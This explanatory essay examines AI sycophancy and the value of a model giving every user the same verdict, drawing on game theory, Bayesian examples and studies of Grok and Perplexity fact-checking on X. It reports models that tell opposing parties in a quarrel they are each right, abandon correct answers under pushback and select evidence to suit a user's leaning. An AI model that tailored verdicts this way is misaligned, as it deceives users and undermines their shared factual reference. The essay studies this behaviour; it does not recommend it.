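# Uniform truthfulness and sycophantic tailoring: the value of one AI model giving every user the same answer

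## What are truthfulness, tailoring and sycophancy in a model that serves everyone?

A large language model is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and one such model can now serve hundreds of millions of people. Unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same entry, a language model writes a new answer for each person who asks, so it can give different people different accounts of the same fact. Researchers usually discuss this problem as sycophancy, which is roughly a model's tendency to agree with its user.

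Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Tom, disagree about whether speed cameras have made their town's main road safer. Ruth asks an AI model to confirm that the cameras are only there to raise money and haven't made anyone safer, and it replies that she is right. Tom writes to the same model that the cameras have obviously prevented injuries, and it replies that he is right. When they next argue, each can claim to have checked, without knowing what the model told the other.

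### How one model gives two answers

A developer trains one model, which fixes a very large set of numbers called weights, and runs copies of those weights for every user. The context, which is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, differs between users. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An answer is therefore a draw from a distribution, P(answer | question, user), where "user" stands for everything in the context that bears on the person asking. Changing that part of the context can change the distribution, even when the weights and the question stay the same.

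A stated opinion is the plainest cue a model can use to tailor its answer, and a leading question like Ruth's has much the same effect. Identity cues are subtler. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the user mentions a political affiliation or group membership but no belief, and the model has to infer which answer such a person would like. A model can also use information the product has stored. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a settings menu where ChatGPT users choose a base style and tone and adjust its warmth, and they mention models that draw on memory of the user to personalize responses. Users can also write standing instructions.

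The operator, the business that builds an app on the model, adds its own instructions, which the user usually can't see. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that the user may not know about this instruction. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list a later revision of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, that covers memory and personalization, among other things.

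Tailoring is any change in an answer that comes from what the model knows or infers about the user. Answers can also differ for other reasons. The software draws words at random, so Ruth could ask her question twice and get two wordings, occasionally even two conclusions. Users of one product may also get different models. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI began giving GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paying ChatGPT customers but not to people on the free plan. An operator's slant is not tailoring either if everyone who uses the app gets the same slant, although Ruth and Tom would still get different accounts from two apps with different slants.

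Researchers can isolate tailoring with a swapped-user test, in which they ask the same question and change only the user's description or stated view. They need to repeat each version many times and compare how often each answer comes up, because a single pair of answers might differ by chance.

### Truth and sameness

Truthfulness means asserting only what the evidence supports, with confidence that matches the evidence. Suppose injury crashes on the camera road fell from 20 a year to 12, while on similar roads without cameras they fell from 20 to 17. Minor rear-end collisions on the camera road rose from 5 to 9. A truthful answer is that the cameras probably prevented some injuries, though fewer than the raw fall suggests, and may have caused some rear-end collisions, but that the numbers are small enough to leave real doubt. Saying that the cameras have definitely prevented injuries claims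 more than the evidence supports, even if it turns out to be correct.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published a year before ChatGPT's release, was an early and detailed proposal to hold AI systems to standards of this kind. It distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An honest system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one asserts only what is true, or very nearly so. The paper prefers standards based on truthfulness, partly because outsiders can compare a statement with the world more easily than with a machine's "beliefs", if it has any. It also describes a loophole in honesty. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for asserting some convenient falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

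No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized as such. Some bodies would certify systems before release, and others would judge complaints afterwards. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture these bodies, or that an official mistake might become doctrine. Partly for that reason, they would let a system put forward almost any unorthodox view, as long as it marked the view as doubtful.

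They also anticipated Ruth and Tom's situation. Millions of people can read an article, but they all see the same words, whereas a conversational system can fit its words to each listener. It could even lie to the people who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who know most, so the people able to expose the lie would never see it.

Uniform truthfulness is truthfulness whose factual content does not depend on who is asking or what they already believe. A standard that judges one statement at a time does not require this sameness. But a model could also give every user the same false answer. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

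A model can say only true things and still give different users different answers. It could tell Ruth that roads without cameras also improved and that rear-end collisions nearly doubled, and tell Tom that injury crashes fell by 40 per cent. Both answers are accurate, but they push Ruth and Tom towards opposite conclusions. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose would allow both, because it doesn't depend on why a system chose a statement or how the listener interprets it, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer a fact. They also want systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they think this is too vague to enforce at first.

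Their stopgap is a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. The user asks a follow-up question, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind, and a truthful system has to say yes if it would. This would probably work in the speed camera case, but only if Ruth asks the question, and she has little reason to ask after reading that she was right all along.

### Verdict, emphasis and delivery

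An answer can be split into three layers. The verdict is its conclusion, such as whether the cameras made the road safer. The emphasis is which facts it selects and stresses, such as the 40 per cent fall or the extra rear-end collisions. The delivery is its wording, so Ruth might get two blunt lines and Tom a gentle paragraph with the same content. Uniform truthfulness requires the same verdict for everyone but lets the delivery vary. Emphasis is the difficult layer, because no answer can include everything, and a choice of facts can mislead even if every sentence is true.

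OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints among the ways of steering a user, and it treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as lying by omission. It also includes an example similar to the swapped-user test, in which a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem under the names Mike and Maria, and the model should give both submissions the same score.

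There is decent evidence that a model can change how a verdict is delivered without changing the verdict. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) collected comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case the top human comment had said they were. The researchers had a model rewrite these comments to be more receptive by acknowledging the other person's view, hedging and pointing out common ground. Receptiveness rose by 1.5 standard deviations on their measure, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases. The rewritten comments also scored as more sycophantic on existing measures of "social sycophancy", so those measures partly measure politeness.

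The separation takes deliberate steps, though. The rewriting model had explicit instructions to keep the verdict. When Isley and colleagues only prompted models to be more receptive, deference could rise as well, and they avoided this by first anchoring each model to the judgment it had reached independently. The verdict in these cases is also very coarse, since it records only whether someone is in the wrong. A rewrite that hedges more and dwells on common ground could shift the emphasis without changing the verdict, and a check on the verdict would miss it.

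### Which tailoring is sycophancy?

Plenty of tailoring is harmless or useful, such as a simpler explanation for a child. Sycophancy is tailoring that moves an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear without evidence to justify the move. Users do sometimes supply such evidence. Suppose the model would give an 80 per cent probability that the cameras helped, which is odds of 4 to 1. If Ruth would hold her opinion whether or not the cameras worked, hearing it should not change the model's answer. But if she pastes in a corrected crash count that is twice as likely if the cameras did nothing as if they helped, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, halves the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. The model should move to 67 per cent whether Ruth or Tom supplies the count. Dropping further to agree with Ruth, say to 40 per cent, would be sycophancy.

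Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal along these lines by Atwell and colleagues, which defines sycophancy as any shift towards the user's position beyond what a rational Bayesian would make. This definition also covers questions with no known right answer, but somebody has to decide what a rational Bayesian would have concluded.

Other definitions classify sycophancy by subject. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model correcting a verifiably false claim and then accepting it, and opinion sycophancy as a model starting out neutral and then endorsing the user's opinion as its own. Uniform truthfulness mainly concerns the factual kind. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes also grading cases by severity, based on how much accuracy the answer sacrifices and what consequences it might have.

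The fullest taxonomy so far is the one Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, after reviewing 70 papers. They ask whether the model accommodates the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or by implication. The numbers below are counts of papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
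|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Adopts or validates the user's opinion (30) | Praises the user or their work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) |
| Implicit | Leaves a false premise uncorrected (11) | Selects or omits evidence to suit the user's leaning (16) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) | Softens or avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

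Most research has studied whether models openly give in to users on facts, which is the easiest kind of sycophancy to score. A model can pass those tests and still choose which facts to present to suit the user. Sycophancy benchmarks can also give opposite results. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice.

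Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, and 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. This is not very surprising, since the respondents publish on sycophancy or related topics, and 47 of them had written papers in the review. Their disagreement is more informative. Each expert rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The reliability of the average over all 106 was 0.960, so the group produces a dependable ranking even though individual experts differ on what counts as sycophantic.

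That ranking fits the three layers fairly well. Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback scored highest, at 2.13. Presenting information selectively to support the user's opinion scored 1.75, while mirroring the user's communication style scored −0.27. On average, these experts rated slanted emphasis much closer to a false verdict than to a change of tone. They gave −0.56 to simpler answers for users who appear less educated. That seems right for simpler wording, but a model can easily simplify an answer by leaving out the rear-end collisions.

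### What the neighbours could share

If Ruth and Tom had looked up the crash figures in the town library, they would have had a common reference, meaning a source that people who disagree can both consult, each expecting the other to get the same answer. A common reference is close to what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody is easily shut out. Street lighting is a standard example, because one pedestrian's use leaves no less light for the next, and the town can hardly switch it off for just one of them. A model's answers fit this description imperfectly, since developers keep some of their best models for paying customers.

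Each person's expectation about what the model told the other also matters. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If Ruth and Tom each receive the same true answer in private, but each suspects that the model told the other something else, the answer is not common knowledge between them.

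## What does a shared answer add if each answer is already true?

If a model tells both Ruth and Tom the truth about the speed cameras, its answers can't contradict each other, but they can still differ in emphasis, as with the crash figures. And even if the answers match word for word, the neighbours can't make much use of the match unless they have some reason to expect it.

Now suppose everyone in town knows that the model gives every user the same verdict and the same main facts. Ruth and Tom can then settle an argument about the crash figures by looking them up, since neither can expect to get a more favorable number by asking privately. They may still disagree about whether the cameras are worth the fines.

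A shared answer is also easier to correct. If the model has miscounted the crashes, everyone who asks gets the same wrong count, and one resident who has read the police reports can spot the mistake for everyone. If a developer promises uniform verdicts, two neighbours whose verdicts conflict know that at least one is wrong, even if neither knows anything about road safety. They would expect such conflicts from a model that tailors its answers.

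People also plan around what others know. Suppose some residents want the council to narrow the road, but each will speak at the meeting only if enough others come. Tom may already know the crash figures, but he has no reason to think that the other residents know them and expect him to know them too.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that others know it

Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. When mutual knowledge becomes common knowledge, it can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with an old puzzle about a picnic. Two of the diners, Cathy and Mark, have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will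 keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin at the second.

The cook has told them nothing new about the faces, since everyone could already see some sauce. But the only messy face Cathy can see is Mark's. Before the announcement, for all she knew, her own face might have been clean, in which case Mark would have seen no sauce and wouldn't have known that anyone was messy. After the announcement, if Cathy's face were clean, Mark would realize that the sauce must be on his own and wipe it at the first ring. When he doesn't, she knows that her face is messy too, and Mark reasons about her in the same way.

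Nobody can work through an endless list of thoughts about other people's thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people settle on shared practices such as a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account requires only a suitable public basis for common knowledge, such as the cook's announcement. Everyone must have reason to believe that the announcement happened, and the announcement must give everyone reason to believe both that everyone else has reason to believe it happened and that somebody is messy. If people also know that they share the same background information and standards of inference, the rest of the list follows, because each person can assume that the others reach the same conclusions. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because a belief held in common this way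 may be false.

An ordinary chat with a model lacks this kind of basis. The reply on Ruth's screen may give her good reason to believe something about the cameras, but not about what Tom has read. A publicly known rule that the model gives everyone the same verdict would supply most of the basis, because Ruth could infer from her own reply what Tom would get if he asked. She still wouldn't know whether he had asked. A uniform model therefore provides something a little weaker than common knowledge, but Ruth can establish common knowledge by asking the question in front of Tom, much as people on X do when they ask its chatbot, Grok, to check a post in a public thread.

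How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the answer. In a coordination problem, each person wants to act only if others act too. The political scientist Michael Chwe gives an example in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Two colleagues are standing far apart on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one of them can't tell whether the other heard, he stays on the bus, even if they both heard. Eye contact when the friend shouted would have been enough to get them both off.

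Chwe also describes a case that resembles private chats with a model. During the 1996 Republican presidential primary, a firm working for Bob Dole made more than 10,000 phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. But even with identical content, the calls would not produce common knowledge, because a voter who took one had little idea whether anyone else had received one, whereas a television viewer knows that other people are watching the same commercial.

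Some evidence suggests that this difference affects people outside puzzles and anecdotes. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, reports a study by Eric Arias of an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. Listening to it alone at home on a CD player had no significant effect on attitudes to violence against women, but hearing it over the village loudspeaker or in a community meeting did. This is limited evidence from one community, and a loudspeaker also gets neighbours talking, so discussion may explain part of the effect.

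People seem to notice whether information is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos such as one in which two security guards see a coffee spill. In one version the guards are in plain view of each other, and in another each watches from behind a bookshelf. The researchers then asked whether it was reasonable to say that a guard held an 18-layer belief about the other's beliefs, which is far more layers than anyone can follow. When the event was public, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed, against 17.5 per cent when it was private. So most people treat a public event as something everyone can build on, but not what they have seen alone. Users of a chatbot could easily make the same mistake as the 17.5 per cent and assume that what they have seen privately is out in the open.

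A drawback of public information is that people can give it more weight than its accuracy deserves, just because others will be acting on it. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin have modelled this effect.

### One speaker and two listeners

Publicity can change what a speaker says, as well as what listeners can infer about each other. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker faces no direct penalty for making them and the listeners can't verify them. Each listener then chooses an action and does best if it fits the facts. The speaker's interests may differ from theirs.

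A hypothetical road-safety consultant advises both Ruth and Tom. She gains 1 point for each client who ends up believing the truth about whether the cameras work, and 2 points for each client who ends up believing what they wanted to believe. Tom wants to hear that the cameras work, and Ruth wants to hear that they don't. If the cameras work, the consultant earns 3 points for telling Tom the truth and nothing for misleading him. If they don't work, she earns 1 point for telling him the truth and 2 for misleading him, so she loses a point by being honest. The table shows her net gain from telling the truth.

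| | Tom alone | Ruth alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cameras work | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| The cameras don't work | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In private, the consultant would tell Tom that the cameras work and Ruth that they don't, regardless of the facts. If they understand her incentives, both will ignore her and learn nothing. When she has to address them together, any claim that pleases one displeases the other, so her incentives to please them cancel out, leaving only her stake in accuracy. She then does better by telling the truth whether or not the cameras work, and both clients can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one of their examples, a politician can't credibly claim in private to side with either liberal or conservative constituents, but may be credible when addressing both groups together.

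This works only if the temptations are of similar size. If pleasing Ruth were worth 5 points instead of 2, an honest report that the cameras work would gain the consultant 3 points with Tom and lose her 4 with Ruth, so she would tell them both that the cameras don't work. In this example, she is honest in public only if the difference between the two temptations is no more than twice the point she gets for accuracy. Adding a second audience can even make a speaker dishonest with someone she was honest with before, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They mention that people may write less candid letters of recommendation if they know the candidate will read them. If a model gives everyone the same answer, a large or loud group of users could shift that answer in its favor for all the others.

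Current models often behave like the consultant in private. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models 1,000 quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with each quarrel told once from each side. In one, a 15-year-old is angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks about her "much-needed night" out with colleagues. The paper's table of examples shows both being told that they had done nothing wrong. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 43 per cent of quarrels through its consumer app and in 82.3 per cent through its interface for programmers. The models were allowed to give only a verdict, without explanation, so they couldn't say that both sides had a point. Even so, a mother and a child who each consulted such a model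 would get nothing they could use to settle their quarrel.

An ordinary chat has no second listener, but a rule that the model must give every user the same verdict can have a similar effect. Ruth and Tom then get the same message, so it can't please them both.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students, who played for money and switched between the roles of speaker and listener. In the two private games of the mutual-discipline case, speakers told the truth 43 per cent and 62.5 per cent of the time. When both listeners received the same message, speakers told the truth 94 per cent of the time. Subversion also appeared, though less strongly than the theory predicts. Truthful reports fell from 97 to 80 per cent when the experimenters added a listener whose interests conflicted with the speaker's.

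Listeners adapted less well than speakers. In one of the games, a speaker had reason to mislead one listener but a stronger reason to be honest with the other. Speakers addressing both told the truth 92 per cent of the time, yet the listener with the conflicting interest acted on the message only 17 per cent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players considered their own conflict with the speaker and ignored the other listener. Such mistakes tended to fade with practice, but they suggest that users who expect a model to work against their interests might not believe it even if it gives every user the same answer.

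The theory also depends on listeners being unable to check what they are told. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline disappears when speakers can certify what they say. A speaker may even reveal everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. So Farrell and Gibbons's argument applies better to claims that users have to take on trust than to an answer that comes with crash records they can read.

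### What agreement is worth as evidence

We can quantify the damage that tailoring does to a common reference. Tom thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the cameras have made the road safer (odds of 4 to 1), and Ruth thinks the probability is 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4). Both ask a model that answers only "true" or "false".

If a uniform model is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, it outputs "true" with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. Hearing "true" is therefore evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, and Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by 9. Tom's odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 0.97. Ruth's rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 0.69. They still differ, but both now think the cameras probably helped.

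Suppose instead that the model always agrees with the user, but Ruth and Tom still believe it is 90 per cent accurate. Tom hears "true" and moves to 0.97 as before. Ruth hears "false", divides her odds by 9, and falls to 1 to 36, or about 0.03. Both were unsure, and now they are nearly certain of opposite things, although the model has no information about the road. If they find out that it always agrees, they can see that its answer is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then 1 to 1, so Tom stays at 0.8 and Ruth at 0.2. They are no longer misled, but they no longer have a source of information about the road.

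Real models don't flatter all the time. Suppose the model agrees automatically half the time and otherwise reports honestly with 90 per cent accuracy, and that Ruth and Tom know this. Tom hears "true". If the claim is true, the probability of that answer was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, because the model says "true" whenever it agrees automatically and in nine-tenths of its honest reports. If the claim is false, the probability was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for an honest model, so the model's agreement now gives Tom very little evidence that the claim is true.

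If Tom hears "false" instead, the model can't have been agreeing automatically, so its report must be honest. The probability of hearing "false" was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the claim is false and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if it is true, which is still a ratio of 9 to 1. The share of automatic agreement cancels out of this ratio, so a contradiction is equally strong evidence however sycophantic the model is, as long as it sometimes contradicts people. Contradictions do become rarer, since by Tom's estimate a fully honest model would contradict him 26 per cent of the time and this one does so 13 per cent of the time.

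| Model, and what users believe about it | Tom, starting at 0.80 | Ruth, starting at 0.20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and 90% accurate; says "true" to both | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Always agrees; users think it is 90% accurate | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Always agrees; users know this | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Agrees automatically half the time; users know this; agrees with both | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

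The last row shows that knowing about the flattery doesn't fully protect the neighbours. Each correctly treats agreement as weak evidence, but their beliefs still move further apart. The row also shows that flattery harms users who are right. If the cameras do work, Tom can't get the strong confirmation that an honest model would have given him.

Comparing answers partly fixes this. Assume that the model's honest report would be the same for both neighbours, and that automatic agreement with one is independent of automatic agreement with the other. If Tom got "true" and Ruth got "false", that pair of answers is equally likely whichever way the honest report went, so it gives them no evidence and they should return to 0.8 and 0.2. But if both got "true", the model contradicted Ruth, so the honest report must have been "true" and the evidence is back to 9 to 1 for both of them. Their answers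 match only when the model is honest with the person it disagrees with, which is half the time. A uniform model would give them the full 9 to 1 every time, and neither would have to trust the other's account of its answer.

Newspaper readers seem to make a similar adjustment. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) used daily surveys from the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004 to compare readers interviewed before their paper's endorsement with readers interviewed after it. Endorsements shifted voting intentions, but a left-leaning paper's endorsement of the Democrat shifted them less than a neutral or right-leaning paper's did, and the same held in reverse for Republicans. Nieman Lab (2008) reports their estimate that *The New York Times* had only a 10 per cent chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000. Its endorsement of Al Gore had little effect. By their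 model, an endorsement of Bush would have moved readers' estimates of the candidates nine times as far as the endorsement of Gore.

Newspaper readers all see the same paper, though, so its slant becomes widely known and they can allow for it. A sycophantic model slants its answers towards whoever is asking. Tom can't easily detect this from his own long record of answers that agree with him, because he would see much the same record if the model were honest and he were usually right.

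### What has to hold for a common reference to work

The calculation assumed a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, its answer would be useless, however many people shared it. Flattery always gives the right verdict to one of two people who disagree, so a uniform model that was wrong more often than right would do worse than a flatterer. Even the 90 per cent model gives both neighbours the wrong answer one time in ten, and then neither has a different answer that might raise a doubt. Lewis had this possibility in mind when he regretted the word "knowledge".

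Both sides also have to trust the source. Suppose Ruth suspects the developer of favouring the authorities, and thinks its model would answer "true" 90 per cent of the time if the cameras work and 60 per cent of the time if they don't. For her, that answer favours the claim by only 1.5 to 1, and she moves from 0.20 to 0.27. Tom, who trusts the model, still goes to 0.97. The gap grows from 0.60 to 0.70, although they have read the same answer and each has reasoned correctly from their own view of the source. Giving them the same answer can't make up for a difference in trust, and Ruth's suspicion may well be reasonable.

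Finally, each must expect the other to get the same answer. People may already expect this without much evidence. *AI Gossip (2025)*, a philosophical paper on what chatbots tell people about others, says that anyone who asks a model for its opinion of the journalist Kevin Roose will, "one might think, get the same answer". This expectation is harmless if the model gives everyone the same answer. But if the model has agreed with both neighbours, Ruth will expect Tom's phone to show what hers shows. When he insists that it shows the opposite, she has more reason to suspect Tom than the model.

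## Do people already use AI answers as a common reference?

On X, Tom could show Ruth exactly what the model told him, because anyone can tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, Elon Musk posted that she had tried to run people over. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) reports that somebody then asked Grok, which Musk's own company makes, whether the video evidence supported this, and Grok's answer contradicted him.

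People often use AI answers as a common reference. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks made to the chatbots Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, which was 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

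People were still asking Grok whether posts were true in early 2026. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) took a 10 per cent sample of requests to Grok from January and February that used one of a few stock phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million over the two months. Some were jibes at the person who wrote the post, and an AI model that sorted the requests classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question.

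### The argument that chatbots draw people together

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media* (2026), treats the exchange about Good as a sign of something larger. He distinguishes converging media, which bring people's pictures of reality closer together, from diverging media, which pull them apart. His main example of convergence is American network television. In the mid-1960s, about 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three networks' newscasts. With so few channels, networks had little to gain from being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. His modern example of divergence is social media, where an algorithm picks posts for each user, so two neighbours can get contradictory accounts of the world from the same company.

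Matthews groups language models with television. Developers train them on much the same text, so they tend to agree about basic facts. A model also behaves "basically the same way for everyone" until somebody gives it context. Some heavy users give it a lot, but he expects short questions from everyone else to matter more for public opinion. He calls television's consensus limited and slanted.

The philosopher Dan Williams took up the idea in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes its central claim that language models are a "technocratising force", returning to experts some of the influence that social media took from them. One of his reasons is that companies hoping to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone would damage their product, and risk lawsuits, if it gave out partisan or false information.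 Another is that a model can politely go through the evidence with each doubter and address that person's objections. This second reason depends on tailoring the explanation to each person while keeping the verdict the same. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own experience of using the models.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who makes the models. Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it. Their training data overlap, their researchers move between the same few employers, and they train their models to stay close to mainstream expert opinion. People also seem to be replacing the many websites they used to visit with AI answers. In one study the essay cites, the share of Google searches that ended without a click rose from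 54 to 72 per cent when the results page showed an AI summary.

Both essays appeal to the history of printing but draw different lessons from it, so the historical comparison doesn't settle very much. Matthews sees the press as a diverging technology because it let readers compare texts and notice that they conflicted. The Argument stresses that printing also spread a standard form of English and made uniform laws and central record-keeping possible.

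The Argument also considers the objection that people can get a chatbot to argue for almost anything. It replies that the printing press also produced conflicting books while a few institutions controlled production. That is a fair point about who holds power over information, but a common reference depends on the answers people receive, and a company with complete control of its model can still give Ruth and Tom opposite answers.

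There is some evidence for convergence beyond these essays. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots against tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) published a reply calling the analysis questionable at best. Even if Burn-Murdoch is right, a chatbot could make Ruth and Tom less extreme while giving them different crash figures.

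Matthews says sycophancy gives him "the most pause". He suspects that it affects a minority of users, after they have given the model a lot of context, and that the prospect of paying damages is pushing companies to train models not to do it. But he says that he doesn't know this, and that sycophancy may be more common than he thinks. His argument is strongest for a question asked without context, to a model that knows nothing about the person asking. Products that remember their users add that context to every question, even a short one. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* makes the opposite prediction to his, that a personalized AI between each person and the internet will further fracture collective sense-making. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologists Brady and Finkel expect advertising to make models flatter users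 more.

### Two bots checking the same posts

The requests on X offer a more direct test, because two bots often checked the same post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that the people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Despite their different users, both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier research.

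The two bots agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 per cent, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, they disagreed more mildly. If at least one bot hedged in each of these milder cases, then the bots contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time when both gave a definite verdict.

Wack and Warren found similar figures. They gave Perplexity's search model a sample of the posts that Grok had judged. Where Perplexity's model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones.

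The 13.6 per cent, which Vox finds encouragingly small, seems less encouraging if the point is to settle arguments, since about one time in seven a Grok user and a Perplexity user could each get an official-looking ruling against the other. But people had already found these posts doubtful, and human professionals disagree about such posts too. On a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7 per cent, both significantly lower. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through the API did better, and did not differ significantly from the humans.

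The study's numbers have changed as the work has continued. Wack and Warren cite the same study for a count of 1,555,275 requests and for a comparison on 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9 per cent against 59.3 per cent). These results are for the bots of 2025, and newer models may do better. The bots probably do worse on breaking news than the average suggests. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents one period when Grok did badly, and Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* advises strongly against relying on a single Grok verdict about fast-moving events.

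Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that such fact-checks change minds about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. But when the researchers disclosed which model had written the check, responses to Grok divided along party lines, while responses to Perplexity did not.

Ruth's suspicion of the developer caused the same problem in the speed camera example. The problem is unavoidable on X, where every reply carries the bot's name. It also complicates the hopeful reading of the Good exchange. Musk's critics could enjoy seeing his own chatbot contradict him, but an answer works as a common reference only if his supporters accept it too.

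### Public replies and private chats

A reply in a public thread differs from a private chat because everyone sees the same text. If Grok told Tom that the cameras had obviously prevented injuries, and two replies later told Ruth that they were just a way to raise money, other readers could point out the contradiction. They could also see how each neighbour had worded the question and judge whether a leading question had skewed the answer. If Grok flattered one side, it would do so in front of the other, much like the speaker with two audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's model.

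The public record helps outsiders as well. Indicator runs a dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok, showing the number of fact-checks requested and the median reply. Anyone who suspects that Grok has given them an unusual answer can compare it with what other people got. A private chat leaves no such record. Tom can send Ruth a screenshot, but it won't show his standing instructions or what the product had stored about him, so she can't tell from it what answer she would have got.

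Still, few people see most of these replies. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. They also found that 76.8 per cent of users called on Grok only once. A typical reply is therefore public in roughly the way that a document in a town archive is. Ruth can look it up if she knows about it, but Tom can't assume that she has, so it falls well short of common knowledge.

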